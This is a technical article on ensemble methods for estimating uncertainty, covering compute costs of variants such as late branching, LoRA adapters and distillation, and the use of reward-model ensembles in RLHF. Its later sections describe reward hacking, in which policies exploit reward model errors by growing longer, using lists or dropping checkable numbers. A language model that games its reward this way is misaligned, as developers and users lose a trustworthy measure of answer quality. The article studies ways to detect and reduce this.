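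When training text is plentiful, single larger models have mostly outperformed ensembles so far. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained byte-level models of several sizes on the same data. Three models with 51 million weights each had a pooled loss of 0.795 nats per byte, while one model with 170 million weights had a loss of 0.764. By the 1/M rule, five of the smaller models would reach about 0.792, still worse than the single model despite having 50% more weights in total. Most of their ensembles of two or three public models also had a higher loss than a larger model with the same budget.

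The single larger model's lead over the ensemble generally narrowed as the models grew, because the benefit of combining models shrinks more slowly with size than the benefit of making one model larger. If both trends continue, any ensemble would eventually outperform a single larger model, but the model size at which this happens is very uncertain. For one model family with an equal training budget, two models would overtake one at between 20 and 750 billion weights per member, and three would overtake two at between 1.3 and 620 trillion. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the irreducible loss.

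In one comparison, an ensemble of two models with 371 million weights each had a loss of 0.5594 nats per byte, while a single model with 759 million weights trained on the same text had a loss of 0.5650. A single model with 598 million weights, trained on a quarter more text, also reached 0.5594 and used the same total training compute as the pair. The pair therefore did better only when the single model could not have more text. None of these models had finished its planned training schedule, which makes the result less certain.

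On specialized text, such as chess games and chemical formulas, where members disagree more, many ensembles did beat the larger model.

Scarce data explains much of the difference between these results and those of Kim and colleagues. Once a model has learned most of what it can from 200 million tokens, adding weights helps little, and averaging out the random variation between training runs helps more. If new text is still available and the only goal is better prediction, a larger model is usually the better choice. But a single model has no members whose disagreement can be measured, so someone who needs a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty has to look at ensembles that take less compute.

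### Branching late from one training run

The members can share the beginning of training. In late branching, one network trains for a while, and several copies of it then continue separately with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect on pairs of byte-level models. If the pair shares the first b of T units of training, the share of disagreement lost is approximately

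lost share = 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Models that share half of their training disagree about 63% less than models trained separately. A five-member ensemble that shares a fraction f of its training uses as much compute as 5 − 4f full runs. The table combines this with the paper's disagreement formula, assuming the formula applies to every pair of the five models.

| Shared part of training | Training compute for five members | Disagreement lost |
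|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 runs | 31% |
| 25% | 4 runs | 46% |
| 50% | 3 runs | 63% |
| 90% | 1.4 runs | 82% |

Disagreement falls fastest, relative to the compute saved, when the models first begin to share training. Sharing a tenth of the training saves 8% of the compute but loses nearly a third of the disagreement. The researchers measured shares between 0.5% and 62.5%, so the last row is an extrapolation. The formula is wrong for completely shared training, where it gives a loss of 86% instead of 100%. The researchers also had only one original run per model size.

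Training fewer separate models is usually better than training more models that branch late. By the 1/M rule, three separate models recover 67% of the loss that an unlimited number would recover. Five models that branch halfway take the same compute to train but recover only 80% of the remaining 37%, or about 30%, and they take more compute to run. On this measure, late branching is worthwhile only when there isn't enough compute for two full runs.

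Snapshots from a single run also save training compute, but they have the same weakness, as the image experiments by Fort and colleagues showed.

### Low-rank adapters on one language model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a new task. It keeps the model's large weight matrices W₀ fixed and learns a small correction to each:

W = W₀ + BA

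If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A LoRA ensemble stores W₀ once and trains a separate pair of A and B, called an adapter, for each member.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph proposed LoRA ensembles for language models and found that they consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) uses five adapters on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to answer multiple-choice questions. Its training penalty treats the pretrained model as the prior, so the ensemble captures uncertainty about how to adjust that model, but not about what other pretrained models might have learned.

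The savings are mainly in memory. For 16 members, Mühlematter and colleagues measured the following costs on one GPU:

| | 16 full networks | 16 adapters on one network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 16 × 87 million | 1.12 × 87 million |
| Memory for prediction | 22.1 GB | 2.3 GB |
| Time per image | 83 ms | 14.8 ms |
| Time for one pass over the training data | 1,824 s | 1,832 s |

Training takes just as long. It also needs 15.8 gigabytes of memory because all the adapters train together, whereas full networks trained one after another need only 2 gigabytes. Prediction still requires a separate calculation for every member, since the members' internal values differ after the first adapter. The delay is shorter because the members are processed together, which a GPU can do efficiently when it has only one image to classify. The saving would probably be smaller on a GPU already busy with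 many inputs.

These ensembles did well on several tasks. The table shows their results for classifying short film reviews as positive or negative, with eight members in each ensemble.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.5% | 0.345 | 6.4% |
| One network with an adapter | 91.6% | 0.292 | 5.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.9% | 0.364 | 6.1% |
| Eight fully fine-tuned networks | 93.2% | 0.234 | 4.7% |
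| Eight adapters | 92.7% | 0.208 | 3.8% |

On recordings of everyday sounds, adapters and full networks were almost equally accurate (91.1% and 91.3%). On photographs in 100 classes, 16 adapters were more accurate than 16 full networks (82.5% compared with 79.8%) and much better calibrated. Part of this advantage did not come from ensembling, because a single network with an adapter had a lower NLL than the 16 full networks. Training fewer weights seems to have prevented overconfidence. Ensembling still helped, since one large adapter with nearly as many trainable weights as the 16 small ones was only 77.0% accurate.

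Mühlematter and colleagues also found that the adapters disagreed more than the full networks did. But the full networks were a weak baseline for disagreement, because they all started from the same pretrained model, and networks fine-tuned from one model tend to end up in the same basin of the loss landscape.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a harder standard for comparison, models trained separately from the beginning. They stopped training byte-level models 62.5% of the way through and trained two adapters on each for the remainder. The two adapters disagreed only 9% to 18% as much as separately trained models did, while two full copies that branched at the same point disagreed 25% to 38% as much. Pooling the two adapters also gave a worse loss than finishing the training of one full model.

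The two studies therefore differ on whether adapters are more or less diverse than full copies of the same pretrained model. The adapters' starting values may explain part of this. In the language experiments, B started at zero, so both members initially made identical predictions, while Mühlematter and colleagues describe random starting values for both matrices. The tasks also differed, since one study fine-tuned image classifiers for a new task and the other continued the original training. Neither result suggests that adapters can recover the disagreement between separately pretrained language models. An adapter ensemble is a reasonable way to improve the calibration of a fine-tuned model, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that the underlying model is right.

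### Several members inside one network

A batch ensemble shares even more. All members use the same weight matrices, and each member multiplies the rows and columns by its own numbers. For the matrix with 16.8 million weights, each member adds only 8,192 numbers. In the tests by Mühlematter and colleagues, batch ensembles worked badly on transformers. On the photographs in 100 classes, a batch ensemble with 16 members was 68.8% accurate, compared with 76.6% for one ordinary network.

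A packed ensemble divides the units of one network into groups that don't exchange information, so each group acts as a separate, narrower network. Splitting a layer into five equal groups leaves each group with 1/25 of the original connections. The designer can widen the layer to compensate, but this adds back some of the connections that the split removed. Like the 150-million-weight language models, members that are still too small may share errors that averaging can't remove.

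A shallow ensemble copies only the last layer, and the copies are called heads. For the digit network in Klein's tests, ten heads increased the number of multiplications by 2.7%. On the faster of two processors, a batch took 3.0 milliseconds with ten heads, compared with 2.6 for one head and 25.5 for ten full networks. In a very small network, where the last layer makes up much of the network, ten heads tripled the computation.

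Heads that use the same internal features tend to make similar predictions. Klein therefore examined a method that rewards them for disagreeing on unlabelled images unlike the training data. Rewarding disagreement on the training data instead makes good predictions worse. In a test, the heads' disagreement separated unfamiliar images from clear digits with an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 99.0% for a five-member deep ensemble. For separating unfamiliar images from ambiguous digits, the scores were 96.2% and 93.9%.

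The drawback is that the designer has to choose the images on which the heads should disagree and tune the reward carefully. On a simple curve-fitting task, a deep ensemble gave good results with less tuning. High disagreement on one kind of unfamiliar input may also be a poor predictor of disagreement on kinds the designer did not anticipate.

Monte Carlo dropout saves training and storage, but each sample still requires a run of the network. On pulse signals from known patients, it did slightly better than five separate networks, but its results vary a lot. In the film-review test, it lowered accuracy by almost eight percentage points. On the curve-fitting task, Klein found that dropout's epistemic estimate did not rise in most regions without data.

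Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, train a network whose output is the set of weights for another network. Different random inputs produce different weights, and each set acts as an ensemble member. They compared this with ten separately trained networks for reconstructing medical scans and forecasting temperatures:

| Method | Training time, scans | Time for 1,000 predictions, scans | Forecast score, temperature (lower is better) |
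|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 47 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 0.034 |
| Ten separate networks | 441 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 0.013 |
| Generated weights | 49 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 0.012 |

The method cut training time by nearly 90%, but prediction was hardly faster because every sample still needs its own run. The forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which doesn't measure whether the epistemic estimate was right. When Chan and colleagues inserted an artificial hot spot into a weather map of Canada, the epistemic estimate from the generated weights isolated it best.

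### Paying for about one network at prediction time

For a service that answers millions of requests, extra computation during training may be worthwhile if it reduces the computation needed for each answer. Distillation trains a single network, the student, to imitate an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight language models write new text, then trained a student with 300 million weights on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the student's size. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary model and needed an eighth of the ensemble's computation to run.

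Much of that improvement didn't require an ensemble. When a single 300-million-weight model wrote the extra text, a student of the same size reached about 3.43, roughly two thirds of the way from 3.57 to the better student's 3.36.

An ordinary student also has only one output distribution, so it cannot represent disagreement among the members. If three members are certain of one token and two of another, the student learns probabilities of 60% and 40%, which look like noise in the data. Ensemble distribution distillation, which Fathullah and colleagues studied for translation, trains the student to reproduce the spread of the members' outputs as well as their average.

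Another option is to pair the model with a smaller one. In *Asymmetric Duos*, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) combine a large image classifier with one that needs 10% to 20% as much computation. They take a weighted sum of the two networks' raw scores, choosing the weights that minimize the NLL on validation data. If the small network doesn't improve the predictions, its weight can fall to zero.

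The pairs were consistently more accurate than the large network alone once the partner added at least 10% to the computation. They were also better at identifying which answers were likely to be wrong. Simple averaging often made the predictions worse when the partner was very small, so the learned weights matter. Zhou and colleagues measure uncertainty by the probability of the pair's top answer and don't split it into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Disagreement between such unequal networks would be hard to interpret, since it could just reflect the smaller one's mistakes.

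For streaming data, an ensemble can run one member at each time step instead of all of them. *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time* (Bodin and Meding, 2023) tested this on video from cars. As a car approaches a traffic sign, the first network classifies the first image, the second classifies the next, and so on, and the program averages their outputs. With five members, this was about as accurate as running all five on every image, with 20% of the computation. It was more accurate than a single network or dropout, and its calibration on familiar signs matched that of the full ensemble.

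The method relies on successive images showing the same sign. It needs several images before every member has contributed, and after a sudden change the average still includes older outputs. The members' outputs also differ because they have processed different images, so their spread no longer measures only the disagreement between members. A hospital monitor with a slowly changing signal could use the method too, but a language model could not simply rotate its members from token to token, because each token is a new prediction.

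### Cost and remaining disagreement

The table gives approximate resource requirements for five members, relative to one network of the same size. For adapters, the training figure excludes pretraining the shared model.

| Method | Training compute | Stored weights | Computation per prediction | What remains of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 5× | 5× | 5× | All the disagreement between seeds that five members can show |
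| One network with five times the weights | 5× | 5× | 5× | None |
| Branching after half of training | 3× | 5× | 5× | About 37% in byte-level language models |
| Low-rank adapters | About five fine-tuning runs | Slightly over 1× | About 5×, with less delay on an idle GPU | 9% to 18% in byte-level language models |
| Several heads on one network | About 1× | About 1× | About 1× | Differences in the last layer only |
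| Monte Carlo dropout, five runs | 1× | 1× | 5× | Varies, and is often too low |
| Generated weights | About 1.1× | One generating network | About 5× | Promising on weather and medical scans |
| Ordinary distillation | 5×, plus generating text and training the student | 1× | 1× | None, though the student keeps most of the gain in loss |
| Small partner model | 1.1× to 1.2× | About 1.1× | 1.1× to 1.2× | No usable split |
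| One member per video image | 5× | 5× | 1× | Mixed with changes between images |

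## Using disagreement to train and steer language models

Developers also use ensemble disagreement during training to change what a language model learns to write. Some methods lower an answer's score when the ensemble members disagree about it, because the score may be wrong. Others raise the score, because the answer may be worth exploring.

### Reward models and their errors

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, which should be higher for answers that people would like more. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. If the two answers get scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

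p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimizes the NLL of the recorded choices.

Developers then use the reward model's scores in place of human ratings. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the language model, called the policy, to raise its average score. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the original model.

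Both methods favour overrated answers as well as good ones. If the reward model overrates one answer in a thousand by a wide margin, best-of-1,000 sampling will often select such an answer. As optimization continues, the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical signs. Training also moves the policy's answers away from those in the preference data, so the reward model scores increasingly unfamiliar text.

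### Combining five scores

An ensemble can help if only some of its members overrate an answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same question, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
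|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and short | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Off topic | 5.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 | 2.20 | 1.4 | 1.22 |
| Long and empty | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

One model scores the off-topic answer much too high, so that answer beats the good one under the mean, but not under the other two rules. All five models score the long, empty answer too high, so it wins under every rule.

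Taking the minimum doesn't require choosing λ, but the minimum becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of fifty is 2.25 below.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a distribution of possible rewards and derives the cautious score from one principle. A standard formula of this kind, from robust optimization, is

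score = −τ ln[(1/M) Σ exp(−rₘ/τ)]

The score approaches the mean for large τ and the minimum for small τ. In between, it is roughly the mean minus σ²/(2τ), where σ² is the variance. With τ = 1, the good answer in the example scores 1.99 and the off-topic one scores 1.71.

Any such rule makes sense only if the models' scores are comparable. Preference training determines only the difference between two answers' scores, so a model that gives them 1 and 0 fits the data as well as one that gives them 11 and 10. The two models make identical predictions, but their scores for each answer have a variance of 25. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

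### Whether disagreement tracked the errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the uncertainty estimates before others used them as a penalty. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Each copy started with different random weights in its last layer and trained on a different bootstrap sample of the data.

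They first used disagreement to choose training data. From each random set of 16 unlabelled comparisons, their program requested the human label for the comparison with the most disagreement, up to 4,096 labels in total. The resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. An earlier team had reported gains from a similar method on most of its simulated robots and Atari games.

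To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on all the data. This gave them the true probability for every comparison, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each one. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, enough to explain about 13% of the variation. The pooled probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated.

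They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They also suggested that thousands of members might be enough. This seems optimistic because, for scores that follow a bell curve, the relative noise in a variance estimate falls from 100% with three members to 22% with 42, so adding more could remove little further noise. The experiment covered only one task, and people's choices on it are noisy. Main-size reward models trained on all the data agreed with the human labels only about 62% of the time.

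### Ensembles against overoptimization

Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles could still improve the policy. Because human ratings of every answer would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 7 billion weights as the "gold" standard. It labelled the preference data, and they trained five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million weights each, on those labels. The five shared their pretraining and differed only in the random weights of the output layer and the data order. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

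The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules for combining the reward models' scores (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

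Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing the variance reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, stopped overoptimization with no noticeable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which made the policy clearly worse.

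Disagreement also rose during training, as expected if the policy was exploiting individual models' errors. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

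These results are the strongest evidence for ensembles as a remedy, but the gold standard was itself a larger network. The experiment therefore could not reveal flaws that people would notice but the larger network would not detect.

### Different pretraining, same bad habits

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and directly tested the suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Each pretraining run used a different seed and, because none got through the whole text collection, a different part of the text.

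The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed more about answers selected for high scores. When two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

The researchers then built ensembles of five. The table shows how often the selected summary beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model:

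| Scored by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Giving each member a different pretraining seed more than doubled the gain from ensembling, which supports Gleave and Irving's explanation. The rule for combining the members' rewards mattered less, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining seeds also showed the least reward hacking. A language model not trained on the ensembles' preference data detected more hacking than the larger reward model did, so evaluators trained on that data can make ensembling look more effective than it is.

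Members of even the most varied ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. The policy trained on the ensemble followed the same trends as policies trained on individual members.

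In each case, the policy had moved far from the preference data, into a region where all five reward models extrapolated in the same way. The models disagreed little there, so penalizing disagreement could not push the policy back.

### How shared errors limit the remedy

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n, but an ensemble whose models share a bias converges to the biased answer.

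Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas for both the error and the disagreement. If every model's error has variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the mean score = σ² [1/M + ρ(M − 1)/M]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M

The error variance and the disagreement always add up to σ². For five models with σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the error variance is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.4. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore be weakest where the mean score is least reliable.

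As with other ensembles, one cannot detect the shared part of the errors from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab conclude that this requires either outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer, or assumptions about how the errors arise.

If the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean score. With v = 0.6, the bound is 2.0 points for 32 answers and 3.4 points for 12,500. Searching over more answers therefore increases the effect of any error that remains after averaging.

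In a test on school mathematics problems, five scoring models were used to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. On the 120 test problems, selecting by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with about 7.2% for a single model on average. Perfect selection would have reached 37%. Selecting by the minimum score and penalizing variance among the scores both reached 10.8%, one more problem than the mean. This small test gives no reason to prefer a more complicated rule to the mean.

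The starting model may matter more than the uncertainty method. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles of output layers, ensembles of low-rank adapters, dropout and a Bayesian output layer, and found that none was consistently best. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned to score answers. *RewardUQ* did not train a policy, so it doesn't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

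Researchers continue to apply these rules in new settings. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten output layers on one model with 2 billion weights, found that they scored the same answers quite differently, and used the variance when training the policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applied the minimum to a method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It derived an implied reward from each of several policies and used the lowest.

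### Disagreement as a reason to explore

There is less reason to avoid disagreement when a program can check answers exactly, because a high score then means the solution is good. Someone looking for the best way to pack circles into a square, for example, wants one record-breaking solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score but tends to settle on a few safe approaches, so the best score stops improving.

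*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* continues to train a language model while searching for solutions to a single problem, and adds a bonus for disagreement. Five low-rank adapters on a frozen model with 8 billion weights take turns writing attempts, in groups of eight. The method measures the adapters' disagreement by their mutual information, averaged over only the 7% of tokens where it is highest so that routine tokens don't dilute it.

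If U is this average for one attempt, the signal that the adapters learn from is

advantage + γ × (average size of the advantages) × (U − group mean of U) / (group standard deviation of U)

The advantage measures how well the attempt scored relative to the others in its group. The factor γ grows when the attempts earn nearly equal scores, which may mean the search is settling on one approach.

Adapters that learn from the same attempts quickly become alike, so the method also rewards them for responding to different directions in their input. On the circle problem, the average mutual information was 0.022 with this reward and fell to 0.0000066 without it.

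The paper tests the method on four mathematical problems against a version with one adapter and no bonus. Higher scores are better. The last two columns measure the variety of the correct solutions by entropy, where two equally common types would give 1 bit.

| Problem | Best score, one adapter | Best score, five adapters with bonus | Variety, one adapter | Variety, five adapters with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
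| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 bits | 1.71 bits |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 bits | 1.23 bits |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 bits | 1.62 bits |

The method kept more variety on all four problems and found solutions 0.2% to 0.4% better on three, a difference that can matter when the goal is to set a record. On circle packing, it matched the best published result for the same language model using 384 attempts instead of 25,600.

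The evidence that disagreement caused these gains is weaker. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain differences this small. Removing the diversity term lowered the circle score to 2.6302, but no run kept that term and removed only the disagreement bonus. The more varied adapters might have found the better packing without it.

An optional feature that stops attempts with low disagreement early saved computation on two problems but lowered the best score on the other two. With it, the second inequality would have scored 0.8415, worse than with one adapter. The paper reports the better setting for each problem and found no way to predict which setting that would be.

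*POETS* (2026) uses the same general idea. It trains several policies as adapters on the last layers of a shared model, gives them different bootstrap samples, and explores where they disagree.

Rewarding disagreement is much riskier when the score comes from a reward model, because it would lead the policy towards the answers whose scores are least reliable. It is better to use disagreement there to choose which answers to show people, as Gleave and Irving tried to do.

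### When the size of the estimate matters

A penalty subtracts the ensemble's variance, multiplied by a weight λ, from an answer's score. The variance must be roughly the right size, because if it is too small, a dubious answer can still beat a sound one. A five-member ensemble underestimates the variance by 20% on average, but a constant proportional error like this is harmless because one can raise λ to compensate. Coste and colleagues also found that a wide range of λ values worked.

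Errors that vary between answers are harder to correct. If an answer's true variance is 1 and λ is 0.5, the penalty should be 0.5. With five members whose scores are normally distributed, the estimated penalty would range from about 0.09 to 1.2 in the middle 90% of cases, even after correcting its average. A search through thousands of answers will favour those whose estimated variance is too low by chance. A λ that works on familiar answers can also be too small once the policy has moved to text where the members share their errors.

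The exploration bonus depends only on relative disagreement within a group of attempts. Multiplying all eight disagreement values by the same number leaves the bonus unchanged, so it doesn't matter that adapters disagree far less than separately trained models would. The differences between attempts still have to reflect more than noise. The paper describes the bonus as vanishing when the adapters become alike, but the formula divides by the group's standard deviation. As written, the formula would keep the bonus the same size and reward tiny differences that are probably noise.

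Choosing which comparisons to label requires only that the uncertainty estimates be in the right order. Gleave and Irving's program needed to find just the most informative of 16 comparisons, but it did no better than chance because the models' disagreement poorly predicted which comparisons had larger errors.
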